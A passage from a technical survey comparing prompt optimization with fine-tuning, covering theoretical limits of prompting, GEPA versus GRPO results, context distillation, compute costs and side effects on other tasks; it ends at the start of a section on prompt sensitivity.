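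An evaluator can also fine-tune the model on the task. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it can't do the task than failure with prompts alone, because changing the weights can produce behaviour that no prompt can. Testing this way matters most for open models, because their users can fine-tune them too.

### A transformer that can run any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can, in theory, compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. A function is computable if some program can calculate it with unlimited time and memory. The same prompt works for every input to the function, whatever the input's length.

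In the proof, the prompt is literally a program. It works on two tapes, A and B, each an endless row of cells that hold 0 or 1. A head on each tape points to one cell. The instructions can move a head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a given value. An alphabet of 23 tokens is enough for every program, because a row of plus or minus signs gives the length of a jump. A very short program, without the tokens that mark its start and end, is

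`A? + + @ A1 #`

The first four tokens make the program jump two instructions ahead if the current cell on tape A holds a 1. `A1` writes a 1, and `#` halts. The program therefore leaves a 1 in the cell, whatever was there before.

The transformer runs the program by writing down each step. If the cell holds 0, it writes a token for a jump not taken, then `A1`, then `#`, and finally the output. It uses this record to keep track of the tapes. The recorded moves add up to each head's current position, and attention can find an earlier step at which the head was in the same place. The written steps are necessary, because earlier work had shown that a transformer without them cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A program that takes $t$ steps on a standard theoretical computer needs only on the order of $t \log t$ written steps.

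Qiu and colleagues designed the weights for this purpose. Their theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the best match. It therefore doesn't apply directly to a model trained on text. It also doesn't help anyone find a prompt, because someone has to write the program first.

A trained model can do something similar. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, used a Lag system, a simple model of computation from the 1960s. At each step it reads the symbols at the start of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes part of the start. One such system, with 1,857 rules, can simulate any program. An automated search, which used the rules the model got wrong as feedback, found a system prompt with which Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, an open model from Meta, applied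 all 1,857 rules correctly at temperature zero. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had earlier found such a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro and a system of 2,027 rules.

Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when a model fails to show a computable behaviour, the failure "can, in principle, be attributed to a failure of prompt engineering". The inference is valid but has little practical use. At each step the model only has to apply one rule from a fixed list, while a simple outer procedure moves along the string. Even untrained networks with random weights could do this once the researchers had trained a code that translated the symbols into suitable inputs. If a prompt made Llama 4 simulate a chess program step by step, it would show little about the model's own ability at chess, because someone else would have written the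 program. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves "programmability", or how easily someone can find a prompt for a given behaviour, which is mostly what capability evaluations are about.

### How hard it is to settle whether a prompt exists

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt exists that makes a given transformer perform a task well enough. The prompt can be up to a length that grows as a fixed power of the length of the answers. NP-completeness means that a proposed prompt is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds a working one quickly in every case. The proof converts any 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, into a transformer and a task for which a working prompt exists exactly when the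 puzzle has a solution. The result holds even if the task has only one question.

This result applies to the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the success of many ordinary searches. But unless P = NP, it rules out a fast procedure that could determine, for any transformer, whether a working prompt exists. Safety evaluators would find such a procedure very useful.

Yu and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible combination of answers with prompts of the permitted length. At temperature zero, a prompt and a question together produce one output, and there are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so short prompts can't produce every long answer. With an extremely long prompt, the question is such a small part of the text that two questions of the same length, ending in the same token, get almost the same answer.

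This appears to contradict Qiu and colleagues, whose single transformer can compute anything. Yu and colleagues reply that this transformer is a special construction. One relevant difference is that its attention goes entirely to the best match, however long the prompt is. In the transformers they study, as in most real ones, attention spreads over all the tokens, so every extra token takes a share.

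### What a prefix can change in attention

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, first released in 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi derived a limit on prompting from the attention calculation. They studied prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors before the input at every layer. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any text prompt or soft prompt placed before the input, so those prompts can't do anything that prefixes can't.

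Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without a prefix, and let $a_i$ be the share it gives to a prefix of one vector. With the prefix, the share for position $j$ becomes

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 40% to another. If the prefix takes half, the shares fall to 30% and 20%, but their ratio is still 3 to 2. The output of the attention step changes from $t_i$ to

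$$t'_i = (1 - a_i)\,t_i + a_i\, W_V s$$

where $s$ is the prefix vector and $W_V$ is a matrix of fixed weights. The prefix adds the same vector whatever the input is, and the input affects only how much of it is added.

Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer with a single attention head to sort numbers in ascending order. The model learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order by redirecting its attention to the largest numbers. Prefix-tuning failed to teach it this because its attention stayed on the smallest numbers.

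The first version of the paper concludes that prompts and prefixes can draw out or combine skills from training, but "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". A later version changes "cannot" to "may not be able to". The weaker wording is more accurate, because the formulas compare attention over the same content vectors with and without the prefix, and that comparison is exact only in the first layer. Later layers receive vectors that the prefix has already altered, so their attention can shift. Writing out intermediate steps also adds new content for the model to attend to. The sorting experiment is good evidence about a very small transformer, but it doesn't show which tasks a large one can't be prompted to do.

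### Two coins that no prompt can describe

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found limits that don't depend on how attention works. They treat training text as a mixture of tasks and a prompt as evidence that changes only how probable each task is, which makes prompting a case of Bayesian conditioning. A long enough prompt can single out one task in the mixture, but there may be no prompt that produces a target that is itself a mixture of several tasks.

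They demonstrated this with coin flips. Suppose a model has learned from many sequences, each produced by a different coin, and each coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a prompt of $h$ heads and $t$ tails, an ideal model's belief about $\theta$ has a density proportional to

$$\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}$$

and its probability of heads on the next flip is

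$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

A single coin with $\theta = 0.2$ is easy to specify. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails gives a predicted probability of heads of 21/102, or about 0.206, and longer prompts in the same proportion bring it closer to 0.2.

Now suppose that each new sequence comes from one of two coins, with $\theta = 0.2$ or $\theta = 0.8$, chosen with equal probability. The ideal prediction for the first flip is 0.5. If it lands heads, the probability that $\theta = 0.8$ rises to 0.8, so the next prediction is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. More heads bring the prediction close to 0.8, but never above it, because neither coin has a higher $\theta$.

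A prompt must contain equal numbers of heads and tails for the predicted probability of heads to start at 0.5. The table shows the predicted probability of another head after an unbroken run of heads for the two-coin ideal, the trained model with no prompt, and the trained model with each of two balanced prompts.

| Heads seen so far | Two-coin ideal | No prompt | 2 heads, 2 tails | 10 heads, 10 tails |
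|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

With no prompt, the model is close to the ideal at first but becomes too confident after a long run. The prompt with two heads and two tails corrects the prediction after ten heads but makes the earlier ones worse. No prompt with $h$ heads and $t$ tails fixes both, because the density $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$ never has more than one peak, while the target has peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 and nothing in between.

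Genewein and colleagues checked this with a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They tried all 64 text prefixes of six flips, along with three kinds of prefix made of learned vectors. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the ideal, while the best six-flip text prefix did not. For the two-coin mixture, no prefix of either kind reached the ideal, and lengthening the prefix to 25 did not help, but fine-tuning all the weights did reach it. The theory covers only text prompts, so it had not ruled out success with soft prompts, whose learned vectors can put a network into states that no sequence of flips could.

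There are exceptions. If the model had been trained only on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, it would match the target without a prompt. Genewein and colleagues also describe a model that treats its prompt as a program specifying the target, and such a model can reach any mixture. They call this construction artificial, but a model that follows English instructions is fairly close to it. A user can tell it that the coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and it may have learned enough statistics to use that fact. The coin model can't receive such an instruction because its only input is flips.

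Prompting also cannot make a model do a task that differs substantially from everything in its training mixture, because no prompt can raise the probability of a task that starts at zero. With large language models, it is hard to know which tasks these are because nobody has a full description of the mixture.

### Three kinds of shortfall

A developer who gets a disappointing score needs to know whether a better prompt can improve it. Yang and Li divide the causes of low scores into missing knowledge, too little room for the output, and misunderstood formats or instructions. They conclude that prompt optimization can fix only the misunderstandings.

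The study tested four families of optimizer. Two search over prompts built from separate components, one making random changes and the other guided by a profile of the model's strengths. The other two, GEPA and ESPO, rewrite prompts in response to failures. The eight tasks were financial analysis, contract extraction, mathematics and five public benchmarks. Most of the results come from one model, qwen3.8-flash, on which no optimizer produced a statistically significant gain.

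Unless stated otherwise, each search had 5 development, 8 validation and 20 test examples. Tests this small can miss a useful improvement. On some tasks, the model also had no room to improve. It already solved all 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, so that result provides no evidence about prompts.

The evidence on missing knowledge comes from two harder benchmarks. One of them, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions, and the study used 190 of them for testing. Five methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%. GEPA ran for 28 iterations without accepting a new prompt, so it returned its starting prompt, which scored 87.3% in one run and 88.6% in another. That difference can only be noise, because the prompt was the same in both runs.

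On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the researchers chose 90 problems on which the model was about 10% accurate. Each of the six methods they compared got two or three of the 30 test problems right. At that accuracy the standard error is 5.5 points, so the test might not have detected even a prompt that doubled the score. A further round with 100 problems found no significant difference between GEPA's prompt and the original ($p = 0.219$). An exact McNemar test gives this value when two prompts have different results on only six problems and one of them gets five of the six right. GEPA had added rules about chemical notation and approximation methods in physics, but these did not raise the test score.

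Yang and Li infer from these ties that the model lacked the necessary knowledge. They did not test this directly by putting the missing facts into the prompt and checking whether the score rose. Prompts can supply facts, as the contexts in *CL-bench* did, but an optimizer with no outside source of information can add only what the model that writes the prompts already knows or what the feedback reveals.

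For the second kind of shortfall, Yang and Li limited the model's output to 150 tokens. The score fell to 0.15, and all six optimization methods stayed at the lowest level the scorer gives. No prompt can fit an answer that needs 300 tokens into 150, but an instruction to be brief can help when the model writes more than it needs to. Such an instruction may have helped in Batorski and colleagues' experiments. Yang and Li's model had its built-in reasoning switched on, which may have used up the 150 tokens before an answer began.

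The claim that prompts fix misunderstood formats has the least support. No test on a real model isolates a format error and then shows that optimization removes it. The closest result is GEPA's gain with GPT-6 on financial analysis, but that seems to be a different kind of improvement, since the new prompt clarified accounting terms and the order of the calculations. After the researchers deleted the rules that GEPA had reconstructed from the scorer, accuracy was still 62%, compared with 41% for the original prompt.

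The size of that gain is uncertain because the winning prompt has two reported scores, 0.844 and 0.891. The paper's figure of 0.14, and its division of that gain between copied rules and better instructions, are based on the evaluation that gave the lower score. The higher score would make the gain 0.19. The scores differ by 0.047, more than the effect attributed to the copied rules, so it is unclear how much those rules contributed.

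Some searches made the results much worse. One method began by changing the prompt according to rules based on the model's profile. On financial analysis, where the original prompt scored 0.667, three of its five runs ended between 0.13 and 0.15. On contract extraction, one of its three runs fell from about 0.98 to 0.17. A second method started from the unchanged prompt, and all 12 of its runs stayed within a few thousandths of the original score. The different starting points are a more likely cause of the drops than the one Yang and Li's explanation implies. They credit the second method's stability to building prompts from separate components, but the first method did that too.

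The collapses also inflate one of the study's positive results, a gain of up to 0.79 from reusing a prompt optimized for another task. For the largest gain, a prompt optimized for mathematics scored 0.978 on contract extraction, while a new search for that task produced a prompt that scored 0.185. The original contract prompt scored 0.977, so almost all of the gain came from the new search making that prompt worse.

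Yang and Li recommend identifying the kind of shortfall before searching for a prompt. A few failed examples are often enough for a first test. A developer can raise the output limit, add the relevant facts by hand, or state the required format, changing one thing at a time. If adding the facts makes the answers correct, the system needs a way to retrieve facts, and rewording the instruction is unlikely to help.

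## How prompting differs from fine-tuning

Prompt search and fine-tuning can pursue the same score. With the model's weights written as a subscript, that score is

$$J(p, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,s(M_\theta(p(x)),\, y)\,\big]$$

Prompt programming searches over $p$, and fine-tuning changes $\theta$. A fine-tuned model still receives a prompt, although often a much shorter one.

A prompt search has to propose revisions and test them. A training program can instead calculate how a small change in each weight would affect a loss $L$, which measures how badly the model is doing, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

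$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. One step of full fine-tuning adjusts all 8 billion weights of a model such as Qwen3 8B, whereas one revision of a prompt changes a few sentences.

Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, describes prompting as a search among the behaviours a fixed model can produce, and fine-tuning as a way to change which behaviours it can produce. But fine-tuning may also just make a model do by default what some prompt would have made it do.

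### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which are inputs paired with good responses. If $y^*$ is the demonstrated response to $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

so each step makes the demonstrated tokens more probable. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this gives every demonstration equal weight, however well the model already handles the question. Its own method samples two answers per question to estimate the model's success rate, then scales the step accordingly.

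Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score the model's own answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each training question, and a program gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's mean score $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

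Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The weights then move roughly in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

which makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

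A simpler alternative, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples many answers, discards the wrong ones and runs supervised fine-tuning on the rest. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares it with GRPO, which also learns from the wrong answers and from the ranking within each group. The GRPO runs took 300 steps with 8 questions per step and 8 answers per question, or 19,200 rollouts.

Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$:

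$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. The pair is called an adapter. A variant called QLoRA reduces the memory needed for training by storing the frozen weights at lower numerical precision, as described in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

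### Soft prompts and prefix-tuning

Gradient descent can also find a soft prompt, by calculating how the loss depends on each number in the prompt's vectors and adjusting only those numbers. A soft prompt of twenty vectors, each of length 4,096, has 81,920 adjustable numbers. Prefix-tuning adjusts vectors in the same way at every layer of the model.

If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position in a text prompt can hold one of 50,000 vectors. A soft prompt can use any vector, but Sharma and Henley note that the resulting prompt is specific to one task and hard to audit or reuse.

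Dingler counts soft prompts as model training, and in practice they have more in common with a LoRA adapter than with a text prompt. Soft prompts and LoRA adapters are both files of numbers that a training program produces from examples, and both work only with the model they were made for.

| | Text prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | Propose and test | Gradient | Gradient |
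| Data | Inputs and a way to score outputs | Usually inputs with correct outputs | Demonstrations, or inputs and a scorer |
| Access needed | Sending text to the model | The model's internal calculations | The weights, or a supplier's training service |
| Extra cost per call | Every added token | One position per vector | Little or none after merging into the weights |
| How to undo it | Edit the text | Remove the vectors | Detach the adapter |
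| Readable | Yes | No | No |
| Calls affected | Those that include the prompt | Those that include the vectors | Those that use the adapter |

Prompt optimization and fine-tuning differ more in how many rollouts they take from their training examples than in how many examples they use. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA and GRPO the same 150 training examples for HotpotQA, and *Is it RL or Data?* trained with GRPO on as few as 73 questions.

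Fine-tuning with an adapter is easy to reverse, because removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Removing a single bad rule is harder with an adapter than with a prompt, where a developer can delete the sentence that states it.

Developers often can't fine-tune the strongest models, and this often settles the choice before they compare methods. A stronger model without fine-tuning can also outperform a weaker one with it. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 with no optimization, while Qwen3 8B averaged 48.9 after training with GRPO. Prompts written for one model can also work on another. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0.

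### What a long prompt costs

Suppose an optimized prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the one a fine-tuned model would need, and the system makes a million calls. The extra text comes to two billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model with $N$ weights performs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to read or write one token, and about $6N$ to train on one. Reading the extra text therefore takes

$$2 \times 10^9 \times 2N = 4 \times 10^9 N$$

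operations. A GRPO run of 24,000 rollouts, at an assumed 2,000 tokens each, writes 48 million tokens and then trains on them:

$$4.8 \times 10^7 \times (2N + 6N) \approx 3.8 \times 10^8 N$$

On these assumptions, the training run takes about a tenth as much computation as the extra prompt text, and fine-tuning saves computation overall after about 96,000 calls.

Prompt caching changes the result by storing the model's internal calculations for the opening of a prompt and reusing them for later calls that begin with exactly the same text. The fixed part of the template therefore has to come before the input. If caching cuts the cost of the extra tokens by 90%, a million calls cost about as much as the training run.

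Actual bills can differ a lot from an estimate based on this count of operations. Writing tokens is slower than reading them, training often takes several attempts, and a fine-tuned model may need its own hardware. The developer also has to train again whenever they switch to a better base model. The amount of computation also depends on the kind of training. *Large Language Models* cites figures from OpenAI's early instruction tuning, in which the supervised stage used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and a version with reinforcement learning used 60, about twelve times as much.

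The length of a prompt depends on the method used to find it. GEPA's prompts, which contain only instructions, were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's prompts, which include solved examples.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. They report that GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO trained rank-16 LoRA adapters with 24,000 rollouts per task.

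| Task | Unoptimized | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The percentages are differences in points, and most of the average comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full search used 3,593 rollouts, since nobody could know in advance that no better prompt would turn up. Counting whole searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

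The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's written feedback listed the documents that the pipeline had failed to find, while GRPO learned only from scores because its formula cannot use such a list. A reflecting model's ability to use this feedback is a real advantage of prompt search, but it means the comparison shows the value of the feedback as well as the value of searching over text.

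The GRPO run may have been too short. It gained only one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They tried several training settings by hand. They also trained all the weights on a shorter HoVer pipeline and found a similar gap, so the small adapters probably don't explain it. Neither check tested a much longer run.

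*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Lakshya Agrawal, GEPA's first author, is also one of this paper's three lead authors. The paper again uses Qwen3-8B, and its reinforcement learning method is CISPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates advantages the same way. On CodeIO, where the model predicts what a Python function will return, GEPA's prompt raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 41.4%. On a harder version of HoVer, accuracy rose from 2.6% to 10.1% with GEPA and to 19.7% with reinforcement learning.

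The CodeIO result comes after 1,100 training steps of 256 rollouts each. That is about 280,000 rollouts, nearly twelve times GRPO's budget in the original comparison. The longer run probably explains part of the reversal, but the tasks and the training algorithm also changed. GEPA's original lead therefore supports choosing prompts over training only when the budget is small and the feedback is informative. Both comparisons use the same small model from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

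Prompt search can also reach its call limit before it finds a better prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 runs (71%) of the prompt optimizer GEPA returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged when limited to 250 calls. With 1,000 calls, 5% did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

### Learning from the same examples

Prompting and fine-tuning can also be compared by how well a model uses the same information when it is in the prompt and when it has been trained into the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with facts that no model could have seen before, mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset into the prompt, then asked questions that required a step beyond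 what the text stated.

One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always comes before the description. In the test, the model had to name these celebrities from their descriptions. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it then tended to give the names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question.

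The gap was smaller for inferences with made-up words, such as concluding from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Prompting also did much better at combining two statements into a conclusion. But prompting helped very little when the text gave only one fact about a category and the model had to work out everything that followed from it.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data matched prompting and in many cases beat it. The original failures therefore came partly from what the training text left out. A model with the facts in its prompt can work out a reversal when asked, whereas training had mostly strengthened the direction in which the text stated the facts.

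Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reach a different result with a different kind of task. They invented formal languages, in which a set of rules determines which strings of symbols are valid. They gave 18 open models from 2022 to 2024 up to 1,024 valid strings, either as training data or in the prompt. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones, including near misses with one or two symbols changed.

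Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from other languages. Both generalized only to languages close to the original. Prompting results also depended heavily on the model and the language's symbols, while fine-tuned models of different sizes performed about equally well.

The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. Lampinen and colleagues' questions mostly require combining a few stated facts, which a model can look up in its prompt. The formal languages require extracting a pattern from hundreds of strings, a task better suited to repeated gradient steps. The choice of dataset can also change the result. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalized better than prompting to unfamiliar data on MNLI, an entailment dataset in ordinary English, although the two methods tied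 on formal languages.

### Searching over prompts and weights together

The score depends on both $p$ and $\theta$, so a developer can optimize both, and the order in which they do so matters. Soylu and colleagues reported in 2024 that prompt optimization and fine-tuning can give complementary gains, according to *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026).

Tiwari and colleagues first optimized a prompt with GEPA and then trained the model by reinforcement learning with that prompt fixed. The model reached 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on the harder HoVer, practically the same as with training alone. A larger budget for the prompt search made no difference on HoVer. Training apparently taught the model whatever the prompt had supplied. The reverse order worked better, with GEPA raising the trained model's accuracy on HoVer from 16.4% to 19.3% in a separate evaluation.

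Fast-Slow Training alternates between prompt search and reinforcement learning. Every six training steps, GEPA searches for prompts that suit the current weights and returns up to eight. Reinforcement learning then divides each group of answers among these prompts. Training therefore computes advantages by comparing answers written under different prompts, and the model learns from whichever prompt produced a better answer. The method reached 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on HoVer.

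Those scores come from runs with the same number of training steps, but GEPA added 45% to 48% more rollouts per step on these tasks. Even so, the combined method reached the best score of training alone in a third of the steps and with 51% fewer total rollouts. *P^2O* (2026), which also combines GEPA and GRPO, counts GEPA's rollouts in its comparison. In each pass through the data, it uses six training rollouts and two GEPA rollouts per example, against eight for GRPO alone.

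The benefit is easiest to see when a model almost never succeeds. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about finding a path between two points in a network. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and with training alone the success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With GEPA added, some answers were correct by about step 50. GEPA used written feedback on where each path went wrong to produce prompts that led to the first correct answers, which training could then build on.

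How much the weights and the prompt each contribute varies by task. On HoVer, the jointly trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, the evolved prompt scored 10.6% with the original weights, and the two together scored 21.2%. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because the starting model in that experiment was poor at following instructions.

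Joint training also makes the model depend on the prompt it was trained with. On CodeIO, the jointly trained model scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it, whereas the model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% without a prompt. Simplifying a jointly trained model's prompt later could undo most of what the training achieved.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation removes the need for the prompt by training its effect into the model. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the prompt $c$ and the input $x$. Another copy, the student, receives only $x$ and is trained to produce the same token probabilities as the teacher. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) notes that this avoids the expensive data collection of supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher supplies the targets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training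 Capabilities* (2026) recounts that early versions, from 2021 and 2022, trained fixed texts such as a constitution or a persona into a model.

In the older form, the student imitates responses that the teacher has written. When it later writes by itself, it can make mistakes that never appeared in those responses, and it has had no practice in recovering from them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore have the student write the response $y$ and compare the two models at each token:

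$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are the same. Lowering it makes the student less likely to produce tokens to which the teacher, given the prompt, assigns low probability.

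Ye and colleagues used two system prompts that an optimizer had written, one for medical exam questions and one for recognising hateful or unsafe statements. They tested each on 500 examples:

| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | Ye and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
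| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

In every row, the student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it, which is surprising for a method that imitates the prompted model. Ye and colleagues point out, about similar results on mathematics and games, that the student also practised on training questions the original model never saw, so some of the gain probably comes from that practice.

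Selection error also affects the game results. The researchers saved a checkpoint every two steps of a 50-step run and kept whichever of the roughly 25 had the highest test score. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a small grid without falling into a hole, the test had only 128 games and a standard error of about 4 points. Part of the reported 6.9-point gain over keeping the advice in the prompt, from 31.4% to 38.3%, may therefore be luck.

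Distillation can copy a prompt's effect into the weights, but it doesn't replace training directly on the score. When Tiwari and colleagues distilled one of their evolved prompts, the model did better than with a prompt alone but levelled off well below the combined method.

### Effects outside the task

Any update to shared weights can change how a model handles other tasks. Ye and colleagues measured this by testing their Frozen Lake models on IFEval, an unrelated instruction-following benchmark. Qwen3-1.7B followed 67.3% of IFEval's instructions before training, 65.1% after the older form of distillation, and 67.1% after their own method. The 2.2-point drop with the older method is small, but it came from 50 training steps on a game with a 3-by-3 board.

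Training can also damage a model's ability to learn something else later. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then trained it on HoVer, a harder task. Accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run, although a model without the mathematics training learned the task. A model trained first on physics instead of mathematics still reached 19.9%, so the collapse doesn't happen every time. Models from the combined method kept more of their ability to learn in both cases. At equal scores, the KL divergence between their token probabilities and the original model's was also up to 70% lower.

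A prompt cannot cause this kind of damage because it leaves the model itself unchanged. But it can change unrelated behaviour in every call that includes it. In Han and Kim's experiments, optimizing for correct answers also led the model to write out its reasoning even when instructed not to. Dingler gives a larger example from May 2025, when one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. In a chat product that uses one system prompt for every conversation, a bad edit can affect as many users as bad training, but the edit is much quicker to find and reverse because someone can read it and delete it.

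### When each method is the better choice

A text prompt is the better choice when the developer has no access to the weights or can run only a few thousand rollouts. It also suits requirements that change often or differ between customers, and tasks with informative written feedback. With only a few hundred rollouts, an optimizer like GEPA may not find any improvement, and revising the prompt by hand makes more sense. Facts that the model has to combine in new ways should usually stay in the prompt, unless the developer can also generate the inferences and train on those.

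Reinforcement learning is worth using when a program can score answers reliably, the budget allows tens or hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and prompt search has stopped improving before reaching the standard the task requires. If the model almost never succeeds, the developer should first look for a prompt that produces some correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning suits tasks for which many good responses already exist, especially tasks that require a consistent pattern more than new reasoning.

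If a long prompt already works and its content is stable, context distillation can remove the cost of sending it with every call. Caching may save nearly as much with less effort, so it makes sense to estimate that saving first. Soft prompts are useful mainly to someone who has the model's weights, wants to leave them unchanged and doesn't need to read the learned prompt.

In each case, a fair comparison runs the best prompt and the fine-tuned model on the same test set and includes both the prompt's extra tokens and the training run in the cost. If other parts of the system will use the fine-tuned model, the developer should also test it on a few unrelated tasks.

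## How much wording and format change the result

Prompt sensitivity is how much results change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. For example, numbering the options of a multiple-choice question from 1 to 4 instead of lettering them from A to D can change the results, and so can replacing "choose" with "select". A search can exploit such differences, but they also make a benchmark score depend partly on the wording the tester happened to use.

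### Measuring prompt sensitivity

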